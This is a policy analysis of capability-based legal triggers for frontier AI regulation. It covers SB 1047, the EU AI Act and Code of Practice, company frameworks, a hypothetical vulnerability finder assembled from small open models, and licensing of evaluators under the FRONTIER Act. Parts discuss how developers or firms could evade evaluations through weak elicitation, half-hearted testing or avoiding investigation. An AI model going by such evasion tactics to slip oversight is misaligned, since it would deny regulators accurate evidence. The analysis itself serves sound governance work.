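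The version of California's SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 10^26 model did in 2024. *Legal Considerations* describes this capability clause as an attempt to future-proof the bill against better algorithms. After opponents complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million. This narrowed the bill's coverage, because a model now had to meet both the compute and cost conditions, whereas meeting either the compute or the capability condition had been enough before.

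A threshold fixed at 2024 performance has the opposite weakness to the EU's, because ordinary models catch up with it. By late 2026, a great many would probably have passed it. Whether that is a fault depends on whether 2024 performance was dangerous, which general benchmarks can't show.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies have the most experience writing capability thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation,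 and the company's leadership decides.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" as triggers. The company runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold below the critical level, so that it has time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches that level. With any capability trigger, a developer may learn of a dangerous skill only after the model has it, and the lower alert threshold is a sensible way to address that problem.

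Both companies define each level by describing what a model could help someone do, not by a score. Staff weigh test results as evidence of whether a model fits the description, so a company can replace a test that has become too easy without changing the level's definition. The drawback is that the decision depends on judgment, and two careful reviewers could disagree about the same results. Developers sometimes also apply the safeguards as a precaution when they can't rule out that a model has reached a level.

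The companies can also change what happens when a model reaches a capability threshold. In 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced the practice of tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. It included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The state laws require the largest frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish but let them choose the thresholds.

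### A weighted index

The proposal that takes composite systems most seriously is a scoring formula by Eleanor Watson of the University of Gloucestershire. In *Beyond Compute* (Watson, 2025), she argues that repeated sampling, scaffolds and groups of cooperating agents can raise capability without any more training, so governments should assess AI systems on 13 factors. Each factor gets a score from, say, 0 to 10 and a weight, and the result is the weighted sum:

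Score = Σ (factor score × weight)

Training compute and model size each have a weight of 7%. Scaffolding and tool use, which includes the ability to call other models, has a weight of 4%. Autonomy, which includes the ability to create sub-agents, has 11%. "Swarm intelligence", in which many agents work together, is part of a 7% factor for unusual architectures. The compute used to run the system has 9%.

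The formula includes scaffolds but gives them little influence. Suppose a system scores 5 on every factor, for a total of 5.0. Adding a scaffold that raises the scaffolding score to 10 increases the total to 5.2. If the scaffold also raises autonomy and architecture to 10, the total is 6.1. Yet such a scaffold might enable a model that could only describe an attack to carry one out.

A weighted sum also lets harmless features outweigh a dangerous one. Benchmark performance comes under "emergent capabilities", which has a weight of 11%. A system with top marks in that category and zero elsewhere would score 1.1. An open model with top marks for compute, size, data, running costs and openness would score 3.6 even if it had no dangerous skills. Value alignment (how well a system's goals match human values) also adds to the total, so an evaluator would have to reverse that scale to avoid penalising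 better-behaved systems.

Watson states the formula's weights without deriving them and gives no cut-off score. The formula also mixes measured capabilities with inputs and design choices. It is more useful as a checklist of what compute triggers leave out than as a trigger a legislature could enact.

### An agency-written definition

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. CAISI would consult industry and update the definition regularly.

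Her main complaint is that the 10^26 threshold has no strong technical basis. No model on the market had exceeded it when the Biden administration chose it in 2023, and the first to exceed it was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. She expects the threshold to cover too many harmless models as large training runs become common, and to miss capable small ones.

Maldonado's definition would still concern models, and she leaves harms that depend on how people use a system, such as discrimination, to other laws. She doesn't propose a test, a score, or when in development to run the test. Those are the hard parts of a capability trigger, and CAISI is in a weak position to settle them. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the centre, by then renamed, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year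 was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Trump's order of 29 September requires his science adviser to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI, by late November. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the proposal must assess whether the new term should modify, expand or replace the existing legal definition of AI. That could change which products count as AI in federal law, but the order doesn't require a threshold for dangerous capability.

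### The legal objections

According to *Legal Considerations*, the main advantage of a capability-based definition is that it is less likely than a compute threshold to become obsolete as algorithms improve. However, such a definition is difficult to apply.

Capability triggers give developers less certainty than compute triggers, and a developer that can't tell whether a law covers it may spend money on needless compliance or break the law unintentionally. Biden's Executive Order 14110 had both a compute threshold and a capability definition, which covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". A developer can't be as sure that its model meets that definition as it can be of a compute count. The order gave examples, such as helping non-experts to make chemical weapons, and left the Commerce Department to write technical conditions. Until the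 department did so, the reporting duties for general-purpose models depended on compute alone.

Timing is harder to fix by careful drafting. Evaluators generally can't measure a model's capabilities before it is trained, so a capability trigger is poorly suited to duties that should apply during training. It can still work for duties that apply between training and release. SB 1047's dropped clause partly avoided this problem by using the performance one could reasonably expect, which a developer can estimate in advance. But the clause based that estimate on compute, the measure it was meant to supplement.

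A capability threshold may last longer than a compute threshold, but its tests become less useful as models master them or developers learn to train for them, and federal regulations are slow to update. To change a regulation, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, respond and wait at least 30 days before the new rule takes effect. The process takes from several months to several years, and White House review can add several more months. In the 1990s the government defined a supercomputer for export purposes by its theoretical operations per second. Officials kept raising the figure as ordinary computers overtook it, but the measure eventually became useless. Congress can avoid some of the delay by setting deadlines or shortening the comment period in the statute.

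An agency that writes the definition also needs clear authority to do so. Until the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small, and in 2011 a court deferred to the department. Today the court would decide for itself which reading was better.

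Judges would find "advanced cyber capabilities" harder to interpret than "small". If Congress used such a phrase without saying who should define it, a developer whose model had broken into six out of ten practice networks could ask a court to rule that six was not advanced. Congress can prevent this by telling an agency to define the term, as Maldonado proposes. The authorisation has to be broad enough to let the agency change the tests as well as the score that counts as advanced. If it is too broad, however, opponents may argue that Congress has handed over decisions it should have made itself. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935, but some commentators expect it to become stricter.

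These objections apply more to vague capability definitions than to capability definitions in general. A statute could name the dangerous capabilities, instruct an agency to choose and revise the tests, and set a deadline for each revision. None of the instruments in the table does all three.

| Instrument | What is tested | Who tests | When | Where the line lies | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
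| Executive Order 14409 | The cyber capabilities of AI models | The US government; the NSA director designates | During development or before release, if the developer agrees | Classified | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days, then early release to trusted partners |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | The developer in a rebuttal; the Commission in a designation | After the model meets the compute line, or whenever the Commission acts | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | The Act's duties for models with systemic risk |
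| Company frameworks | Mainly the company's own frontier models | The company | During development and before release | Descriptions of severe harm that a model could enable | Safeguards that the company chooses |
| Maldonado's proposal | Frontier models | Not specified; CAISI writes the definition | Not specified | Capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, updated regularly | Duties under frontier AI laws |
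| Watson's index | AI systems, including scaffolds and groups of agents | Not specified | Not specified | A weighted score with no cut-off | Not specified |

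## Would a capability trigger cover scaffolds and ensembles?

A capability trigger could cover composite systems that compute triggers miss, but only if four conditions hold:

1. Evaluators test the assembled system, and not just the models inside it.
2. Something causes them to test it.
3. The test brings out what the assembled system can do.
4. The law names someone who must act on the result.

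If any of these conditions fails, the system stays outside the law however dangerous it is.

Suppose a firm of ten people sells a program that finds security flaws in other companies' software. The program uses three open-weight models, which took 4 × 10^24, 6 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. One model reads source code and marks suspicious passages, another writes inputs that might make the software fail, and a third reviews the results. The firm's search scaffold decides which leads to follow, and a code runner tries each input on an isolated copy of the software. All three models are below both the European and American lines, so the program is in case B (an outsider's system with no model above the line) in all four jurisdictions.

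Suppose also that the law uses the test from the first section, in which breaking into five of ten practice networks triggers legal duties. Each model alone breaks into at most one network, but the finished product breaks into six.

### Testing the system or its parts

If the law applies only to models, evaluators record three scores of one or less, and the firm has no duties. Adding up the scores wouldn't help, because the score of six comes from how the parts work together. The law has to require testing the finished product.

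The trigger then has to define where the product ends. The firm's customers may connect the finder to their own tools, and a skilled analyst may steer the search. Evaluators who include the analyst are partly measuring a person's skill, but if they leave out everything the customer adds, they may miss what makes the product dangerous in practice. A workable rule might cover everything the builder supplies, set up according to the builder's instructions. A customer who adds much more than that has arguably become a builder too.

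### A reason to run the test

A capability trigger depends on a prior rule about who must test, because a system's score is unknown until someone tests it. If that rule covered every builder, a two-person firm with a recipe chatbot would have to test whether its product could break into ten networks.

The usual approach is to use training compute as a first filter. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would then use capability thresholds to decide which models need additional safety measures. This is sensible for single models, but it brings back the original gap for composite systems. None of the finder's models used enough training compute to be selected for testing, so nobody has to test the finder.

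A filter could use something other than training compute, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, contains some candidates. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has developers run light tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Developers can set these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or what the model has access to. A rule based on inference compute or access to tools might pick out the finder. However, the Code uses these points to schedule tests of models that the Act already covers.

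Builders may also prefer not to know whether their systems have dangerous capabilities. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that if dangerous properties triggered a law, developers would have a "perverse" incentive to avoid investigating them. This may be a bigger problem with small builders than with the large companies Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind. A large company has other reasons to test, including its own published framework. The ten-person firm needs to know how many flaws its product finds, because customers will ask, but it can run its business without checking whether the product can break into a network. The law would have to base the duty to test on something the firm can't avoid knowing, such as the purpose it sells the product for.

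Ball and Ramakrishnan also object more generally that a law that applies only after someone has shown a dangerous property can't provide much of the evidence needed to settle which properties of AI systems are dangerous and how to measure them. Researchers still disagree about both questions, and one purpose of regulation is to gather that evidence. The objection is strongest for properties such as a tendency to deceive and weaker for computer security, where an evaluator can at least check whether a system got into the practice network.

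### Running the system at full strength

Suppose the finder has a 5% chance of breaking into each of the ten practice networks on a single attempt. With one attempt per network, it would break into 0.5 networks on average. With 20 independent attempts per network, its chance of breaking into each one rises to 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, and its expected score rises to 6.4. Whether the finder crosses the threshold of five therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluators give it.

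Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar effect inside a single model. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reliably did better on many tasks when it had more computing time to work through a question. In a composite system, the builder can raise both the time per attempt and the number of attempts.

A legislature therefore has to say how hard evaluators should try. If they used the product's default settings, the firm could ship it with a low limit and let customers raise it. If they had an unlimited budget, a system with even a tiny chance of success would eventually reach the capability threshold. It might be better to describe an attacker and give evaluators the same resources. The Code describes such an attacker, although for the purpose of protecting models against theft. It specifies about ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation.

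Evaluators also need the firm's search software and its settings, both of which the firm may regard as trade secrets. If they download the finder's three models and run them in their own harness, they are testing a different system, which could be better or worse than the one on sale. A low score from a poor imitation could do more harm than no score, since the firm could cite it as proof that its product was safe.

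### Someone who can act on the result

Even a correct result changes nothing unless someone has to respond to it. The ten-person firm is the obvious choice because it controls the search software and decides who can buy it. The developers of the finder's models are poor candidates because they can't take back the parameters they published and may not know that the finder exists.

But the duties in frontier AI laws are for companies that train models. A rule to guard a model's parameters against theft is pointless when anyone can download them, and the Code ends that duty once the parameters are public. The firm could more usefully check who its customers are, keep records of what they scan, limit the number of attempts, protect the search software and report serious misuse. A trigger for composite systems therefore needs its own list of duties, because applying the existing list to the firm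 would do little to make anyone safer.

### Where the vulnerability finder drops out

Executive Order 14409 doesn't define an AI model, so officials could conceivably treat the whole finder as one. But they would first have to learn that it exists. The framework lets developers ask about models "under development", and the ten-person firm has little reason to ask because it isn't developing a model.

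Other parts of the order might still affect the finder. The order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, and it specifically mentions AI agents. This applies to the finder's users whatever models it contains, but only after someone has broken the law. The order also creates a clearinghouse where AI companies can voluntarily coordinate their searches for software flaws. If the firm joined, officials might learn what its product can do, but the order doesn't make joining a reason to test it.

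Under EU law, the finder is an AI system and its three components are AI models. *Article 51* of the Act allows only "a general-purpose AI model" to receive systemic-risk status. The European Commission's answers on AI agents say that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as having systemic risk. The Commission could therefore partly consider what a component does inside a product like the finder. But if it designated the strongest of the three models, the duties would fall on that model's developer, and the ten-person firm could switch to another model.

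The firm does have to follow the Act's separate rules for AI systems. The European Commission sorts systems into prohibited practices, high-risk uses, uses that require transparency, and everything else. The high-risk uses include certain products, such as medical devices, and listed uses in eight areas, such as education and law enforcement. A general flaw finder sold to software companies probably isn't high-risk, though the firm might have to disclose that a machine wrote its reports. If none of these rules applied, the firm would have no duties under the Act. When the Commission prepared its proposal, an estimated 85% of AI systems fell into that group. None of the categories depends on whether the system can break into a network.

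The firm could become a model provider by retraining one of its components with more than a third of the original training compute. For the model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10^24, which would cost about $1.4 million at the hardware prices Heim and Koessler assumed. The retrained model would total just over 8 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the systemic-risk threshold, and nobody would have to test what the finder could do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the firm would have to provide documentation, a summary of training data and a copyright policy, and only for its own modification.

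The ten-person firm has no safety framework, and the American state laws don't require it to write one. If one of the finder's models came from a company with a framework, that company may have tested the model before releasing it, but probably not in combination with the other two models and the firm's search software.

### Testing a component inside a scaffold

A regulator can require the developer of a component model to test it inside strong scaffolds. If the developer's scaffold is at least as good as any that builders will use, the score is an upper limit on what builders can get out of the model. The developer's tests could then replace tests of thousands of products, and the developer already has the staff and access to run them.

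The EU Code comes close to requiring this. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk and "not AI systems", but its definition of a model includes versions with access to different tools. Among the sources of risk that developers must consider, it lists a model's access to other AI models and its interactions with them. The rules for testing are in Appendix 3.2. Developers must use state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and more computing time during the test. At a minimum, they must match two things:

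- the elicitation skill of the people likely to misuse the model
- the scaffolds and tools of its expected use, including those that builders already use with similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model

The Code also requires developers to update their report to the EU's AI Office when new tools, more inference compute or new integrations materially change what the model can do or how people use it. For their most capable models, they must generally send an updated report at least every six months. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements made after testing.

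Companies' actual practice is harder to establish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published practices of eight developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, with Appendix 3.2. It reports flexible limits on how much text a model could produce in cyber tests. For tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it reports "pass@5" scores, which count a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

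A pass@5 score measures a small ensemble of five runs that always selects the right answer if any run produces it, so it is a better guide to composite systems than a single attempt. It can still greatly understate what a real product can do if the product makes more attempts. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 23% in five attempts and 64% in 20. Running one model repeatedly also doesn't measure how it would perform alongside a model with different skills.

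Component testing is most useful in case A, where a third-party builder uses at least one model above the line. Suppose the ten-person firm replaced one of its models with one trained on 5 × 10^25 FLOP by a developer that had signed the Code. Products that search for software flaws already exist, so the developer would have to test its model in similar scaffolds. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the developer would have to add safeguards or restrict the model before proceeding. Safeguards built into the model would also affect the finder, even if the model's developer had never heard of the firm. If the model were open-weight, however, the firm or its customers might be able to remove the safeguards.

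The accuracy of the upper limit depends on how much the developer knows about what others will build. The Code requires a description of how a model fits into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware", and developers can do little to match search software that another firm keeps secret. Models that developers judge safe individually can also do things together that none of them does alone. The Code mentions interactions between models as a source of risk but doesn't require developers to test every pairing.

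One of the Code's exemptions also relies on comparing single models. A developer can skip independent testing for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. The new model must not score meaningfully higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A developer that considered how its model might be combined with others might decide that it failed the second requirement, but one that looked mainly at the scores could overlook a modest model's unusual skill that another model lacks.

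In case B, component testing doesn't help, because no component's developer is required to do it. The European Commission says that the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, and the chapter's drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 of them. The developers of the finder's original three models are outside that group unless the Commission designates one of their models. Regulators could extend the testing duty to small models, but then a great many developers would have to build strong scaffolds for harmless models, and each test would still cover only one model.

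### How much danger do composite systems add?

Most composite systems probably add little danger. A scaffold that helps a model plan holidays doesn't make it better at attacking networks, and Gravara and colleagues' combinations of models saved money without beating the best single models. If few composite systems are dangerous in ways their components are not, a trigger that covers all of them would require a lot of testing for a small gain in safety.

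Case B may include especially few dangerous systems. A builder who wants the most capable product will usually choose the strongest model available, which puts the system in case A or, if a frontier developer builds it, in case C. In either case, a developer already has duties for the large model, so component testing might address much of the danger without a separate rule for systems.

However, people who plan to misuse a system don't always choose the strongest model. They may prefer open-weight models because no developer can monitor their use or cut off access, and those models keep improving. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation shouldn't assume dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because the small models took less compute to train. Their argument is a good reason to measure such systems, but they don't offer measurements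 showing that the systems are dangerous.

The case for testing whole systems is probably strongest in computer security. A tool that runs code quickly shows whether an attempt has worked, but an AI system that proposes a biological experiment usually has to wait for someone to carry it out. If composite systems add danger mostly in one field, a trigger limited to that field could provide much of the benefit without covering systems such as recipe chatbots.

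A capability trigger could also apply to a whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers as companies, and their sample rule covers any that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That is a spending trigger, but they also mention a version in which one model's properties bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. A capability trigger could work the same way. Once any of a company's models or systems crossed the line, the company's duties would cover everything it did with AI. This would close the gap in case C for products that a covered developer assembles from its smaller models. It would help with the ten-person firm only if the law counted builders as developers and something caused the finder to be tested.

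The table shows who would have duties under each kind of trigger, assuming the tests reveal what a model or system can do.

| Case | Model-level trigger | System-level trigger | Developer-level trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a third-party builder uses a model above the compute line | The large model's developer, if the model crosses the capability line in the developer's own scaffolds; not the builder | The builder, if something prompts a test of the product | The large model's developer, for all its AI work; the builder only if the law counts it as a developer |
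| B: a third-party builder or small developer uses only models below the compute line | Nobody, unless someone has to test a component and it crosses the capability line by itself | The builder, if something prompts a test of the product | Nobody, unless the law counts the builder as a developer and something prompts a test |
| C: a covered developer builds the system | The developer, for each model that crosses the capability line; a product made from its smaller models can escape | The developer, for the finished product | The developer, for all its models and products once one of them crosses the capability line |

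## Who would run the evaluations, and at what cost?

A capability trigger works only if someone runs the test. That could be the company that built the system, a government agency, a government-licensed private verifier, or a contractor the company chooses. They differ in how much of the system they can see, how well they can test it, how free they are to report bad results, and how many tests they can handle. Testing is also a greater burden on small builders, because a test that a large laboratory could easily staff could occupy everyone at the ten-person firm with the flaw finder.

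### Companies that test their own systems

The ten-person firm knows its product better than any outsider. It can run the search software at full strength without revealing its trade secrets, and it can repeat the test whenever it changes a component. Large laboratories have the same advantages with their own models, and they also have specialist staff.

The obvious weakness is that firms would test their own systems. A firm that scores below five on the ten practice networks avoids legal duties, so it has little reason to try for a higher score once it has a low one. Frontier laws guard against this partly by penalising false statements. The Illinois General Assembly's text bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing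 state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Such penalties may stop a firm from inventing a score, but a firm that runs a half-hearted test and reports the result accurately has arguably made no false statement.

### Government agencies

A government agency doesn't depend on the developer for income, and its staff can work with classified information. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In November 2026 he introduced a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model for review before its first release, and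 again before they deployed a substantially modified version. Each review would last 30 days and could be extended by 30 more.

The agency would need enough staff to run several reviews at once. The projections that Mondaq reports imply roughly 57 new models a year above 10^26 operations between 2027 and 2030. If the bill covered all of them, the agency would have about five reviews under way at any time, or about nine if every review needed the extension. Modified versions would add to the total. The bill would let a developer deploy its model if the agency missed the deadline, so a shortage of reviewers would lead to unreviewed models rather than delays.

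CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has a budget of about $10 million a year, which seems much less than the work requires; the UK AI Security Institute has roughly $80 million. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, notes that an earlier draft of federal AI legislation would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029. CAISI develops tests and compares American models with foreign ones, but it has no power to regulate. King would keep it in that role, supplying methods that other officials and private evaluators could share.

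The EU's AI Office has regulatory power over developers of models with systemic risk, but under the EU's Code of Practice it relies heavily on results that the developers report. To designate a small model because of its capabilities, the European Commission would need evidence that the model's developer may never have gathered.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models for the classified cyber reviews. The American government could then add testers without hiring them all itself. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The extra step would take time and resources, and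 government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal partly answers Gottheimer's objection, because organisations outside the government can have the right facilities. But the centres would still have to find people for the new work, and the proposal covers frontier models, not the thousands of products that other firms might build from smaller ones.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

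The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a detailed plan for private evaluators, which it calls "independent verification organizations". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. The sponsors may still change the plan. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, notable mainly for letting stronger state laws survive, but had not released the full text by the end of the month.

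Under the July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan that described:

- the tests and other methods it would use
- how it would recommend corrections and check that the developer made them
- how its methods would keep up with changes in AI
- the technical qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors

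Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks could advise on the decision.

The independence rules would require verifiers to report their sources of funding and revenue and to audit their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The bill leaves the details to regulation, and they will be hard to get right. King hopes the new market will attract engineers who used to work at major AI companies, insurance veterans, and experts from AI safety institutes. Former employees know how the companies work, but they may still own shares in them or hope to go back.

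The verifiers' income could be a bigger problem than their staff. Each developer would hire a licensed verifier of its choice. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says the bill is aimed at a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). With so few clients available, a verifier could depend on one developer for most of its revenue, and requiring it to disclose that dependence would not remove it.

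The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- The verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified don't have acceptable protection against catastrophic risk.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
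- It has failed to meet its other obligations under the bill.

A verifier can keep its licence when a model lacks acceptable protection if it reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report faults, since they could lose their business by staying silent. It may also encourage them to list every fault they can think of.

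The threat of losing their licence would have to be verifiers' main incentive to do their job properly, because the bill largely protects them from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious physical injury. They would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's willful misconduct caused the harm, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

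### What a licensed verifier would do

A licensed verifier would judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. That is a much broader judgment than whether a product broke into five practice networks. It requires skill in testing models and in estimating benefits that may be spread across the whole economy.

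The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules, but only narrow ones to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. With this access, an outside evaluator testing a composite system wouldn't have to build an imitation of the developer's scaffold.

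The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not withhold unfavorable findings. The developer would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether they were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer would have to send its response to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the verifier's report.

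The verifier would have seven days to submit a supplementary report if new information, new capabilities or a change to a model invalidated an earlier favourable finding. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding, or after a substantial change to a developer's "model, system, or operations". Under that wording, the Under Secretary could order one when a covered developer put an old model in a much stronger scaffold.

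If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

The bill is less clear about serious problems that are not yet emergencies, because it leaves the Under Secretary to specify when corrective action is mandatory. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early. Without them, a verifier could report the same fault several times while the developer kept promising to fix it.

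### Why only "very large" developers must use one

A frontier developer would have to hire a licensed verifier only if it and its affiliates had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending over the same period, would need only a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. Smaller frontier developers would publish reports on their models and report safety incidents.

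King defends these tiers as a way to match scrutiny to risk. He says checking that a company followed its framework is fairly quick, but judging whether the framework is good enough requires a close look at the company's internal operations. Limiting full assessments to the biggest companies also saves scarce experts for those companies.

The argument depends on size being a good guide to danger, and composite systems call that into question. King warns that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue and so escape the highest tier. He also acknowledges that the frontier model may stop being the right thing to regulate, because controls on it can miss what happens when others customise or deploy it. He thinks Congress could then change the definitions and keep the system of verifiers.

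That would require changing how verifiers get their clients. The July bill covers companies based on their training compute and money, and those companies then hire verifiers. Under a capability trigger, the test would have to come before anyone knew whether the law covered a company, and the ten-person firm would have no reason to hire a verifier unless the law required it to or the government paid.

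### What if there are too few verifiers?

Developers could not comply with a duty to hire a licensed verifier before any existed, so the US House of Representatives bill delays that duty. A very large developer would have to hire a verifier within one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client, or 90 days after the developer first qualified as very large, whichever was later. If Commerce took the full 180 days to write its rules and licensed such a verifier the next day, the duty would begin about 18 months after the bill became law.

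The delay protects developers from an impossible requirement, but it has no final deadline. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin. If one small verifier qualified early, its licence would start the one-year period for every very large developer, even if it had room for only one of them. The others would need more verifiers to appear within that year.

Verifiers could also hire specialist subcontractors for parts of an assessment. For example, a verifier with experts in biology could pay a computer security firm to run the cyber tests. The subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and the verifier would remain responsible for the whole report. This should make it easier to enter the market, since no organisation would need every skill itself, but it would not help if several verifiers relied on the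 same few specialists.

The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity, barriers to entry and threats to their independence. The first report would be due a year after enactment, so Congress could learn of a shortage before the duty began, though it would have to act quickly.

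### Contractors that the company chooses

Illinois will need evaluators sooner, because large frontier developers there must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, but doesn't require a licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

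An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety rules, including the framework the developer wrote for itself, and assesses the developer's internal controls. But a developer could pass the audit by faithfully following an undemanding framework. The FRONTIER Act's audits of "large" developers have the same limitation, and the Act's rules on competence, payment and report contents are almost identical to Illinois's.

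An Illinois auditor also has weaker access than a licensed verifier. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and can restrict copying and even note-taking. An auditor who can't take away records will find it harder to repeat a calculation or ask a colleague to check it, though there are good reasons to guard a model's parameters closely.

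Anthropic has proposed an arrangement with less government control than the FRONTIER Act's. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a laboratory and its frontier models. The laboratory could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the result of the assessment.

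The draft has no licensing requirement. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. But CNA also quotes him calling the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

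Bullock's concern also applies to some degree to licensed verifiers. King sees it as a strength of the FRONTIER Act that developers would avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a verifier may be slow and expensive because it is thorough. Licensing reduces this danger by setting a minimum standard and threatening careless verifiers with the loss of their business. Under Anthropic's draft, the companies that choose the evaluators would have much more influence over how demanding the evaluations were.

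The draft also gives evaluators' findings less force. To stop a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge, who would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Hashim writes that Anthropic's head of federal affairs suggested later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

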